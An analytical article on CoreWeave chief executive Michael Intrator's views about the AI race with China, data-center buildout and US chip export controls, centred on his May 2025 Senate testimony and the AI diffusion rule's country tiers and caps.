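# Michael Intrator on AI competition with China and chip export controls

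## Who Michael Intrator is and which chip rules he was asked about

Michael Intrator is the co-founder and chief executive of CoreWeave, an American company that fills data centers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most artificial intelligence (AI) models, and rents them to AI developers. He argues that the contest with China over AI will depend largely on who builds computing infrastructure fastest. He also argues that export controls, government rules that restrict sending certain goods abroad, should protect national security without keeping American firms out of foreign markets. He made these arguments to the US Senate in May 2025, a week before companies had to comply with new worldwide controls on AI chips.

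Intrator ran a natural-gas hedge fund before moving into computing. CoreWeave (2025) told the Senate in its written statement that its founders bought their first GPU in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency. They later bought hundreds of GPUs, then thousands, and looked for other uses for them, first in visual effects and then in AI. The company launched as a specialized cloud provider in 2020. By 2023 it had about 17,000 GPUs in three data centers, drawing about 10 megawatts. At the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 in 32 data centers, drawing about 360 megawatts. Its shares began trading on March 28, 2025, six weeks before the hearing.

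CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, houses, cools and connects them, and rents out the compute (processing power) under long contracts. One of these, with OpenAI, was worth nearly $12 billion when Intrator testified. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned, was $55.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The Energy Mag reported that CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of active power by the end of June 2026, roughly four times as much as 18 months earlier, and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract.

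In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took in $3.66 billion, paid $846 million in net interest and lost $709 million. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, close to three times the revenue it expected for the year. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers, alongside lenders, as an increasingly important source of that money. Because CoreWeave commits so much of other people's money years ahead, it has an obvious interest in knowing where it may put its chips and whom it may rent them to.

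### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology. Anyone who ships a listed item out of the United States, ships it on from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user inside a foreign country may need a license, depending on the item, the destination and the recipient. The bureau reviews the application under a stated presumption. A "presumption of approval" means it will grant the license unless there is a reason to refuse, and a "presumption of denial" means it will refuse unless there is a reason to grant it.

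The list classifies AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip falls into the strictest class if it has at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 if it delivers that performance in a small enough area. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has about 15,800. The rules also cover chips made in other countries if their makers rely on American technology or software, so they apply to processors that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan.

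A rule about shipping chips does not by itself stop a company in a restricted country from renting chips located elsewhere. CoreWeave's customers send code and data to machines in its buildings and get results back over the internet, so nothing on the hardware list crosses a border. To control this remote access, a regulator has to add separate conditions on what the owner of the chips may let other people do with them.

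The controls on China began in October 2022, when the bureau required licenses to send China advanced chips and certain equipment used to make them. The bureau said it was concerned that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the license requirement to more countries and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. In October 2024 it made it easier for foreign data centers outside China to get chips if they accepted security conditions. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and on more chipmaking tools and software. All these measures were based on the view that even a small number of chips could do harm in the wrong hands. None of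 them capped the number of chips a friendly or neutral country could buy.

### The AI diffusion rule

That number came from the AI diffusion rule, which took effect on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The bureau reasoned that training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months, so whoever controls where large clusters are located also has a fair degree of control over who can train these models. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in other countries to buy chips they could not import directly. The bureau therefore required a license to send the most strictly controlled chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by varying amounts for most of the world.

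The rule sorts countries into lists, which most people came to call tiers. Tier one was the United States and 18 allies. The allies were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies from tier one countries could generally keep buying chips for use there without a license, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and nothing changed for them. All other countries were in tier two, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 of them. A company's treatment depended on where it was headquartered as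 well as where it was located, so the Paris subsidiary of an Abu Dhabi company was not treated like a French company.

Tier two had several caps of very different sizes, though people often describe it as having only one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, converts 26.9 million TPP to roughly 1,700 chips. The right-hand column uses the same rate throughout.

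| Route into a tier-two country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country, in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, where the government has given security assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

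Only chips bought under ordinary licenses counted toward a country's cap, which was 50,000 chips at its basic level. The bureau would presume approval of those licenses until the country reached its cap and refuse them after that. Small orders did not count, nor did chips bought by validated companies, which had to pass a security review and come from a country with an agreement with Washington. The bureau set those companies' ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. On paper, one validated company could have had six times the basic cap in a single country by the end of 2027, and several such companies could have operated there.

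Companies based in tier one, including CoreWeave, could apply for a broader status, "universal validated end user", which let them build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries under a single authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security required holders to have no windows in their core server areas and to have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Holders also had to account for their chips twice a year and accept limits on how they spread their computing power around the world.

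The other half of the rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to produce meaningful output. Anyone who steals weights can copy them indefinitely, so the bureau treated even one leak as potentially irreversible. It required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish them) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Tier-one companies that met security requirements had an exception and could even store their weights in tier-two countries. The bureau would presume denial for most other recipients. The control did not apply to models with published weights or to any closed model weaker than the best open one.

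The control on weights also affected CoreWeave's rental business. Without permission, a validated company could not rent out chips to train a model above the threshold for a customer with headquarters outside tier one. It could still rent out chips for inference, which means running a finished model. The bureau also warned cloud companies that if a customer with a parent company outside tier one trained such a model on machines in the United States, they should ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad, or risk having aided a violation. The two foreign customers that CoreWeave named in its statement were Mistral, which is French, and Cohere, which is Canadian. Both countries were in tier one, so these provisions would have limited CoreWeave's ability to win new customers more than its business with those two.

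### What the limits meant for a fleet of 250,000 GPUs

Suppose an American cloud company held universal status and owned 250,000 identical GPUs, about as many as CoreWeave was running at the end of 2024. The regulation set three limits:

- It could place no more than 50 percent of its computing power outside the United States, so at least 125,000 GPUs had to stay in the country.
- It could place no more than 25 percent outside tier one, which is 62,500 GPUs.
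- It could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside tier one, which is 17,500 GPUs.

These limits overlapped, because the 62,500 GPUs allowed outside tier one counted toward the 125,000 allowed abroad. A company that placed all 62,500 outside tier one could place another 62,500 among the 18 allies. It would have needed at least four tier-two countries to reach the first limit, since three countries at 17,500 each come to only 52,500.

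The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), gives the same percentages, though it states the second as the share that had to remain in the United States and allied countries, at least 75 percent. It gives them as shares of chips, while the regulation measures the combined TPP of all the strictest-class chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. The difference matters for a company with a mix of chips, because Nvidia's older A100 scores about 5,000 TPP, less than a third of an H100's score. If half of the 250,000 GPUs were A100s and half H100s, the 7 percent limit would allow either about 11,500 H100s or about 36,500 A100s in one tier-two country.

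The limits were percentages of a company's total chips, so they rose as its fleet grew. A company already at the 7 percent limit in the Emirates, for example, could add 7 chips there for every 93 it added at home. Companies with universal status accepted these limits and in return didn't have to ask permission country by country. A company could also do without that status, ship to the 18 allies under the ordinary exception, and risk running into the national caps everywhere else.

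### The hearing of May 8, 2025

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, chaired by Ted Cruz, titled its hearing "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The four witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Intrator. All four companies made AI chips, rented them out or depended on them, and OpenAI was a large customer of Intrator's company.

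Senators questioned Intrator on May 8, exactly a week before the compliance date. The day before, the Commerce Department had said that the Trump administration would rescind the diffusion rule and write a simpler one. The senators were therefore asking about a rule that no company yet had to obey and that the government planned to drop, and the witnesses could hope to influence only its replacement. The formal announcement followed on May 13. Morrison Foerster reported that the bureau told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule, promised to publish the rescission in the Federal Register, and said that a replacement would come. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still carried the 25 percent limit in late August 2026.

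## Why he sees computing infrastructure as the contest with China

Export controls filled about one of the 14 pages that CoreWeave submitted to the Senate. Far more of the statement was about building data centers, supplying them with electricity and getting permits for both. Intrator's testimony and the two articles he published after the hearing follow the same reasoning, though he did not set it out as a formal argument. In his view, better AI models need far more compute, and compute on that scale needs data centers designed for AI. He expects the country that builds those data centers fastest to lead in AI, and so to gain economic growth, military strength and the power to set standards for everyone else.

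In the first of those articles, an opinion piece for Fox News a week after the hearing, he wrote that the foundation of the new economy "is made of silicon, steel and megawatts". He has good evidence that AI needs large amounts of all three. He has much less evidence that the country that builds fastest will lead, and the comparison with China depends on that claim.

### More compute for better models

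CoreWeave based the first step on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers increase training data, model size or computation. It told the senators that the compute needed to train a leading model had grown about 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2025, and concluded that compute is what limits AI development. Intrator repeated the figure in his opening remarks.

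The number is somewhat higher than its source supports. A 100,000-fold rise over seven years is about 5.2-fold a year. CoreWeave's footnote cites an article in which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates growth of 4 to 5 times a year, or between about 16,000-fold and 78,000-fold over seven years. Epoch published the article in May 2024, so it could not have measured the models of 2025. Even the lowest of these figures is an enormous increase, so the first step of the argument doesn't depend on which one is right.

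CoreWeave also wrote that it takes "orders of magnitude" more compute to get "incremental gains in model performance". It meant this as a reason to build more, but it also implies that a modest advantage in compute improves performance only slightly. If two countries are equally good at designing models and both increase their compute 5.2-fold a year, a country with twice its rival's compute is only about five months ahead, the time the rival needs to double its own. A country with ten times as much is about 17 months ahead.

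Better chips provide part of the growth in training compute. CoreWeave cited Nvidia's figure that training performance rose fourfold in the two years between its Hopper and Grace Blackwell generations. At 5.2-fold a year, training compute grows about 27-fold over two years. The remaining factor of nearly seven has to come from using more chips, running them for longer or wasting less of their capacity, all of which depend on the data center.

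### Data centers designed for AI

General-purpose clouds mostly host websites, manage databases and run office software, which are light tasks that machines can do independently. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on a single job and keep exchanging results. According to CoreWeave, one cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 fiber connections, and a single failed component can slow the whole cluster or even ruin the job. If each connection failed once every ten years on average, the cluster would have about 22 connection failures a day.

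The chips also need more power in less space. In CoreWeave's *How We Win the AI Race*, Intrator wrote that 20 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of servers) was impressive not long ago, and that a single rack now approaches 150. CoreWeave's active power per GPU also rose, from about 0.6 kilowatts in 2023 to about 1.4 at the end of 2024.

CoreWeave's most technical argument concerns what it calls the "AI efficiency gap". Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's theoretical peak computing speed that a training job achieves. The company put the usual range at 35 to 45 percent and said its own platform performed up to 20 percent better than public benchmarks. At 40 percent MFU, a 32,000-GPU cluster does as much work as 12,800 GPUs running at peak speed. A 20 percent improvement raises MFU to 48 percent, equivalent to 15,360 GPUs at peak speed. Matching that output at 40 percent MFU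 would take another 6,400 GPUs.

That is a large saving for whoever pays for the chips. CoreWeave also told the Senate that the United States would keep its edge in the AI race as the company closed this gap. But a 20 percent gain equals less than six weeks of growth at 5.2-fold a year, and the country only gets it once. Even if a cluster could go from 40 to 100 percent, the gain would equal less than seven months of growth. The 20 percent is also an upper limit from CoreWeave's own tests, and Chinese operators can work on their efficiency too.

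CoreWeave's customer list is better evidence that specialized data centers fill a need. Intrator acknowledged to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave's CEO sees a 'violent change'*, that Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest general-purpose clouds, once provided 85 percent of CoreWeave's revenue. The figure doesn't show whether Microsoft wanted CoreWeave's engineering or had simply run short of chips and buildings.

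### Who can build fastest

CoreWeave told the Senate that the ability to build AI infrastructure quickly would be "a decisive factor in the AI race". As evidence of America's lead, it said the country had roughly 40 percent of the world's data center capacity and six of the ten largest markets. Those figures count every kind of data center, including the general-purpose ones that Intrator says cannot run the economy of the 21st century. His argument depends on each country's share of AI compute, which he did not estimate for the Senate for either the United States or China.

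He was more specific about Europe. The European Union planned to triple its data center capacity in five to seven years and to spend €20 billion on five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The total of about 500,000 chips was only about twice what CoreWeave alone was running at the end of 2024, so these plans hardly threatened the American lead. On China, CoreWeave wrote only that national strategies and faster approvals could "compress years into months", and it gave no source or example.

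At the hearing, Cruz asked each witness who was winning. Intrator answered that America was ahead in physical infrastructure and the software that runs it, but that this was also its "Achilles heel", because the country would struggle to get permits for large projects and deliver power to them. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Tech Policy Press's record of the hearing, lists this answer under Cruz's name, but it comes directly after Cruz calls on Intrator and is plainly Intrator's.

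Senator Ted Budd then asked about CoreWeave's experience buying electricity. Intrator distinguished between access to power and to "scale power", meaning enough electricity in one place for a very large site. The existing grid has some slack, he said, but data centers will use it up, and developers will then have to bring new power online under rules that make this hard. CoreWeave cited a national laboratory's estimate that data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

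Intrator called the permitting process "excruciating" when Senator Cynthia Lummis asked him for specifics, and offered to go through them with her another time. Brad Smith of Microsoft had said that the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months, while his company usually got state and local approvals in six to nine. If training compute keeps growing 5.2-fold a year, it will grow between 12-fold and 27-fold during the wait for a wetlands permit. A developer can order newer chips in the meantime, but the building and its power supply may well be too small by the time the permit arrives.

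The witnesses and senators disagreed on whether China has the advantage in energy. Budd said that China's command economy would supply the power it needed. Senator Dan Sullivan thought energy was one of America's advantages because of its natural gas. Smith warned against underestimating China's ability to build power plants, "maybe more and faster than any other country". His warning is probably the best support that Intrator's worry received that day, though nobody gave figures.

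### What has held construction back since

By December 2025, Intrator was stressing a different obstacle. At a Fortune conference in San Francisco, he described "a physical bottleneck" in getting the best compute to the most advanced developers. He said the head of a mining company had told him the shortage extended to copper and other raw metals. Lichtenberg summarizes him as saying that the main constraint was neither funding nor policy. Yet in the same article Intrator lists policy, physical infrastructure and energy as reasons why compute is hard to deliver, so he seems to have changed his emphasis more than his position. The change still matters because Congress can shorten a permit review but can't do much about a worldwide copper shortage within a year or two.

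The executives and investors quoted in The Information's *Why Data Centers Are Falling Behind Schedule* (2025) also expected delays to be one of the defining themes of 2026. CoreWeave nevertheless roughly quadrupled its active power in the 18 months to June 2026. The obstacles evidently did not stop a well-financed company from growing very fast, although it might have grown faster without them.

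In 2026 the political obstacle moved to the states. At the hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI had praised Texas as a model for other states, and Cruz had spoken proudly of CoreWeave's data center in Plano. In August the state's outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to pause new grid connections and begin auditing data centers. In November, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to pause new data centers until the state had rules for them. *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Intrator wrote to her that week, offering to work with her team on finishing projects that already had permits and to help set lasting standards for new ones. CoreWeave's head of government affairs said Hinojosa had made clear that permitted projects could go ahead, but Constantin could not find a statement from her saying so.

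Intrator partly blames the industry for such opposition. Live Terminal, a news site that reposted a CNBC report, quotes him as saying that companies had not done "a particularly good job" of explaining the benefits of data centers. This problem differs from slow permitting, because people who don't want a data center nearby, or who fear higher electricity bills, may want the review to take longer.

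Four days after the letter, he saw nothing that would affect CoreWeave's ability to deliver data centers in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Coreweave的CEO表示* (2026), a one-line item on a Chinese financial news site. This is hard to reconcile with an "Achilles heel", unless he was speaking only of his own company. CoreWeave's prospects are a poor guide to the national problem he describes. The company had already contracted for more than twice its active power, and a pause that spared permitted projects would hurt it less than it hurt the country's ability to build. Such a pause could even make CoreWeave's existing sites more valuable.

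### How far compute explains the lead

Altman told the senators that AI systems have three key inputs (compute, algorithms and data) and that a developer needs all three to make the best models. Smith said that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. Lisa Su, who sells AI chips, said that "even if you don't have the best chips, you can get a lot done". Altman, Smith and Su all wanted more American data centers, but none of them gave infrastructure quite as much importance as Intrator did.

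Su's point was partly about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model and chatbot had caused a stir a few months earlier. When Cruz asked how big a deal it was, Altman said it was "not a huge deal", while Su and Smith took it as a sign that constraints push engineers to find other methods. Intrator called DeepSeek "a starting gun" because it showed a much wider audience that China was a formidable competitor. He is probably right, but he didn't mention that a company with restricted access to the best chips had come close enough to worry people, which is awkward for his own argument.

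Estimates of America's lead raise the same difficulty. At the hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt put China two to six months behind in language models but a couple of years behind in chips. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, put the overall American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). These are politicians' estimates, so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, however, a long lead in hardware has produced a much shorter lead in models. On the simple reckoning above, a country with 2.3 to 3.4 times as much compute as its rival and no other advantage would be six to nine months ahead.

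Better algorithms are one likely reason the lead in models is shorter. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can match a rival's model with less compute, and the constraints Su and Smith described give engineers a reason to look for such methods.

Compute still matters because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, often many of them, and companies need more chips to serve models to users. A modified version of Intrator's first step therefore still holds. A country with more compute can try more ideas and serve more people, but the size of its largest training run doesn't determine how far ahead it is. Ideas also spread more easily than data centers do, especially when developers publish them.

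Another weakness is that the country with the data centers need not have the best models. CoreWeave wrote that its infrastructure "powers America's AI capabilities", and in the next sentence named IBM, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere as customers that rely on it. Two of these three examples show an American company helping foreign developers compete with American ones. OpenAI, which CoreWeave mentioned elsewhere in the statement, would have been a better example. The United States still gains revenue and some influence over who gets the chips, but that is a different kind of leadership from having the best models.

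### What the leading country would gain

To describe the economic gains at stake, CoreWeave cited a forecast by the market research firm IDC that AI would have a cumulative global impact of $20 trillion by 2030, "representing 3.5% of global GDP". The two figures can't describe the same thing, because $20 trillion is 3.5 percent of about $570 trillion, around five times what the world produces in a year. Presumably the $20 trillion is a total over several years and the 3.5 percent is the share in a single year. CoreWeave added that the leading country would capture a "disproportionate share" of the gains, but it did not say how large a share or cite a source. Countries with no AI industry can also gain from using AI, for example by making their hospitals more productive.

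On military strength, the company said AI is becoming essential to weapons, battlefield capabilities, intelligence and cybersecurity. That is plausible, and the government gave similar reasons when it first restricted chip exports to China. This is a reason to stay ahead of China in the AI that armed forces use, but that may require much less than leading in every part of the industry.

The claim about standards is the weakest. CoreWeave wrote that the rules and ethical frameworks for AI would reflect the values of "whichever country wins this race", but a large market with clear rules can set standards without leading in the technology. Smith gave the senators a counterexample from the internet industry, which American companies dominated. Europe passed the privacy laws, and most American companies of any size now follow them at home as well because one set of practices is cheaper than two.

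Intrator discussed the contest with China again in the autumn of 2026, in a Fox Business interview on *The Claman Countdown*. CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Michael Intrator* quotes him as saying that China's government and whole economy understand AI to be "the battleground" on which they must contend with the United States "from an economic perspective". He said that America was ahead and that the question was whether it would do what was necessary to stay there. His view had changed little since the hearing, although he now described the contest in economic terms and left the military aside. In 2025 he had written that America must ensure AI "is developed here on American soil". The 2026 interview also covered CoreWeave's expansion into India, where a data center he had just announced would have 360 megawatts of capacity, as much active power as the whole company had at the end of 2024.

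The same profile quotes him on "pacing", apparently meaning proposals to limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. He called this a rather narrow way to look at it. He said it was imperative for the United States to remain at the forefront, but that it also needed to build guardrails. These aims can conflict, since a guardrail that holds back an American model for six months would use up most or all of the lead that Sacks described.

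## What he says export controls should do

Intrator's written statement to the Senate covers export controls under the heading "Global Diffusion of the American AI Stack". The "stack" is everything that goes into an AI product, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, and "diffusion" means its spread to other countries, which the AI diffusion rule limited. Intrator accepts that some buyers should not get the technology. He objects to controls that keep American companies out of markets where they could sell safely, because he expects rivals to take those markets.

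### Three tests for a rule

CoreWeave said export controls should take into account how precisely they target threats, how much they harm American companies, and how closely allies coordinate on them. These criteria can help test a proposed rule, but all three are too vague to decide a hard case.

The company wanted controls to have clear parameters and focus on technologies, entities and nations that pose "genuine and demonstrable threats". The October 2022 controls meet this standard fairly well because they named China, defined the chips by performance and gave military reasons. The diffusion rule meets it less well because, although its parameters were clear, it capped sales to about 120 countries that Washington did not consider adversaries.

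The Bureau of Industry and Security was partly responding to Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. If controls require a demonstrable threat, regulators may identify a front company only after it has received the chips. CoreWeave did not say whether a plausible smuggling route is enough to justify a control, and much of the case for capping chip exports to tier-two countries depends on that.

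Intrator says in his statement that restrictions "should consider" the effect on American companies' ability to compete abroad, including possible retaliation by other countries and a "chilling effect" on investment. A regulator could consider all of this and still impose the same cap. Suppose a control costs American companies $5 billion a year in sales and delays a Chinese weapons program by six months. Under this test, the regulator would have to estimate the lost sales but would have no guidance on whether the delay is worth the money.

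Intrator came closer to answering that when he told Cruz that national security was "paramount". Taken literally, this means lost sales matter only when choosing between rules that protect the country equally well. Even an expensive cap would then be justified if it made the country slightly safer. He probably did not mean this so strictly, but he gave no other way of weighing security against lost sales.

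CoreWeave asked for close coordination with "like-minded international partners" to make controls effective and keep the world market from fragmenting. The diffusion rule is easy to criticize on this point because it let companies in France and Germany buy freely but capped sales to Poland, although all three countries belong to the European Union's single market. In the statement, CoreWeave did not define "like-minded" or say what Washington should do when an important ally disagrees. Washington could wait, settle for a weaker rule or act alone, but each option has drawbacks.

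Suppose a Malaysian company wants to import 60,000 H100s under ordinary licenses. Under the diffusion rule, the order would exceed Malaysia's basic cap of 50,000, so the bureau would refuse at least part of it unless the Malaysian government had given security assurances. CoreWeave's tests seem to support the sale, because Malaysia is not an adversary and an American company would lose the business if it were blocked. But they include neither a limit on the number of chips nor a standard for proving that the chips will stay in Malaysia.

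Intrator gave a little more detail after the hearing, in written answers to five senators that appear in the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He told Senator Brian Schatz that American technology should spread to allies and like-minded nations "that commit to security and technology frameworks". The diffusion rule already set a higher cap for countries that gave security assurances, a similarity Intrator did not mention. His answer suggests that he could accept conditions on how foreign buyers protect their chips, and that he objected more to the limits on quantity.

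### The argument that rivals fill the gap

He made his main argument for selling widely in an exchange with Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. She said that if Malaysia certified that no chips would leak to China, and the United States could check this, American companies should surely have access to Malaysia's market for cloud services. Intrator, who runs a cloud company, said "Yeah" and turned to a broader point.

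In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Intrator told Cantwell that the world wants to build and use AI and that "nature abhors a vacuum". If Americans stay out, he said, other technology will come in, and buyers will accept it even if it is worse because something "sub-optimal" is better than nothing. He credited the point to Lisa Su of AMD, who had warned that rival technologies would improve as more people used them. On this view, an American company that misses a sale also helps a competitor catch up.

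For this to happen, buyers must be willing to accept worse technology and a rival must have enough of it to sell. CoreWeave's business is good evidence that buyers are willing. The profile *Michael Intrator* reports that CoreWeave has rented out its A100 chips, a 2020 design, through 2029 at what he calls "full freight". An A100 has less than a third of an H100's performance by the export rules' measure, so customers evidently pay well for old chips when they cannot get enough new ones. The comparison with Chinese chips is imperfect because an A100 runs the same Nvidia software as newer models, while a customer who switches to Huawei has to adapt its programs and test them again.

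He offered much less evidence on supply. Neither he nor the other witnesses told the senators at the hearing how many AI chips Huawei and other Chinese companies could make, or how many they could spare for export. He also did not name a country that had bought Chinese chips after failing to get American ones. His warning was therefore a prediction, and its likelihood depends on those production and export figures.

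If ten tier-two countries had each reached the basic cap and wanted another 50,000 H100s, a rival would need 500,000 chips of the same performance to meet that demand, or about 1.6 million if its chips were only as fast as the A100. Countries that wanted fewer chips than their cap allowed would have no unmet demand. The argument is strongest for the few countries that want very large data centers, and those are also the countries where diverted chips could do the most harm.

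Chinese AI developers need chips too, especially since American controls deny them Nvidia's best, and every chip that Huawei exports leaves one fewer for them. Strict controls on China therefore probably leave Chinese chipmakers with less to export, and relaxing the controls might free some of their chips for foreign buyers. To gain influence, Beijing could still export chips that its own developers need. Intrator seems to think it has that motive, since he told Schatz that China wants to make its AI ecosystem a foundation in many countries.

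He also left out that foreign buyers can rent GPUs they cannot import. A Malaysian company, for example, can use GPUs in an American data center, as CoreWeave's customers do. The diffusion rule would not have restricted most of this business. Some governments would refuse to depend on machines in another country, and they might well prefer a Chinese data center in their own. For many businesses, though, remote access would be far better than nothing.

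American companies also might not be able to fill the gap if Washington let them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Intrator had told investors that CoreWeave's prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs", and quoted him as saying that the company is "largely sold out" for several years. When chips are this scarce, lifting a cap lets foreign buyers compete for chips that American customers also want, without increasing the supply.

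Smaller buyers would find this hardest. When Schatz asked about barriers to giving academic and national laboratory researchers access to computing, Intrator replied that large demand from companies and AI labs could make it hard to find capacity for them. He added that CoreWeave gives priority to large, long contracts because they reduce its financial risk. A university in a poor country would presumably face the same difficulty, regardless of the export rules.

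Cantwell proposed a "tech NATO" to guard against a vacuum. The five most technologically sophisticated democracies would set common rules and tell other countries not to buy from suppliers whose products gave a government a back door. She did not want a repeat of Huawei's success in telecommunications, where the United States had objected only after the company had grown strong. Intrator called her proposal "an excellent objective" but doubted it would be enough. He said countries outside the group would still want AI and would "proceed with what they can proceed with".

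This is a fair criticism of an alliance that only gives advice, since a country won't turn down a Chinese supplier for long if nobody trustworthy will sell to it. It is a weaker criticism of Cantwell's proposal, because she had already called for "very broad distribution" of American chips to partners who followed the rules. They disagreed mostly about how much common standards could achieve without enough supply.

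Intrator's argument for exporting chips is also in tension with his call for AI to be developed on American soil, especially while there are too few chips for both. CoreWeave warned that badly calibrated controls could encourage AI development and deployment outside the United States. Exporting chips does the same, because a data center in Malaysia is outside the United States even if it uses American chips. The argument for exports still holds if the goal is for foreigners to use American technology.

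### His verdict on the diffusion rule

Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked each witness what should replace the diffusion rule. He mentioned that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced ones. Intrator echoed Altman and Su, who had just said that they were glad to see the rule go but that some restrictions were necessary. He said that national security came first, and that beyond that it made sense for companies to work with regulators on a framework. He complained that the old rule did not let the industry "participate fully enough" to expect a good outcome, according to Lima-Strong's transcript.

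This is an objection to how the government made the rule. He did not say that the caps were too low, that Poland or India belonged in a higher tier, or that the 7 percent limit on a company's computing power in any one tier-two country would have hurt CoreWeave. He may have thought all of this, but Cruz was asking what should be in the new rule. Brad Smith of Microsoft answered the same question by asking for an end to the quantity limits in tier two.

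The complaint has some merit. The bureau issued the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before addressing public comments. Companies that run data centers could have pointed out practical problems with the rule's percentages and quotas. But they would also have been helping to write limits on their own sales, so more participation would not necessarily have produced a better rule.

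Intrator makes one practical request about export controls in his written answers. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked how Congress could promote competition, his suggestions included "the efficient administration of existing requirements like export license reviews". Reviews could be faster without being more lenient. For a company that wants to install chips as soon as they arrive, a six-month delay in getting a license can do nearly as much harm as a refusal. Large companies can more easily afford staff to handle applications, which may be why he raised the matter in an answer about competition.

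Cantwell introduced one group of written questions to Intrator by warning that "overreaching export controls" could disrupt supply chains and raise costs. He replied that CoreWeave needed predictable prices, certainty about policy and reliable foreign suppliers, but he did not say which controls overreached.

His two articles from May 2025 are no more specific. In the Fox News article, he wrote that policies "can be developed" that protect national security and let American companies compete abroad, but he didn't describe any. By the autumn of 2026 he was making a more commercial case. The profile quotes him saying that the rest of the world is "looking for partners who have experience" in building AI infrastructure.

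Intrator does not seem to have said publicly, at the hearing or since, whether Nvidia should sell its advanced chips to China. He did not respond to Cruz's remark about it. He came closest in his written answer to Schatz, where he wrote that carefully calibrated export controls "will limit the PRC's access to vital AI technologies". So he appears to favor some limits on China, but he has not said which chips they should cover.

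### What CoreWeave stands to gain

CoreWeave told the senators that changes in export controls were among the uncertainties that affect how fast it can build, and that they weigh more on newer companies like itself. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes the founders as "risk managers" first, who never build more than they have contracts for. A company run this way wants rules that last as long as its contracts, so a strict rule that stayed in force for ten years might suit it better than a looser one that the next administration could withdraw.

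CoreWeave's expansion abroad gives it a more direct interest in looser controls. At the end of 2024 it had data centers only in the United States and Europe, where most of the large markets were in tier one. In October 2026 it announced its first in India, which was in tier two. PRISM MarketView's *CoreWeave Commits to 240 MW in India* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *CoreWeave携手AdaniConneX，将在印度建立其首批数据中心*, a Chinese news site's summary of a Bloomberg report, both put the planned capacity at 240 megawatts. The CEOInterviews.AI profile's figure of 360 megawatts is probably wrong, unless it counts something else, such as the power for cooling.

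According to the Chinese summary, CoreWeave will use AdaniConneX's campus in Navi Mumbai, part of a project with the Adani Group, and has the right to double its capacity there. The first data centers should open in mid-2028. At the power per GPU that CoreWeave reported for the end of 2024, 240 megawatts would run about 167,000 GPUs, more than three times India's basic cap under the diffusion rule. Newer chips draw more power, so CoreWeave would install fewer of them, but each would do more computing.

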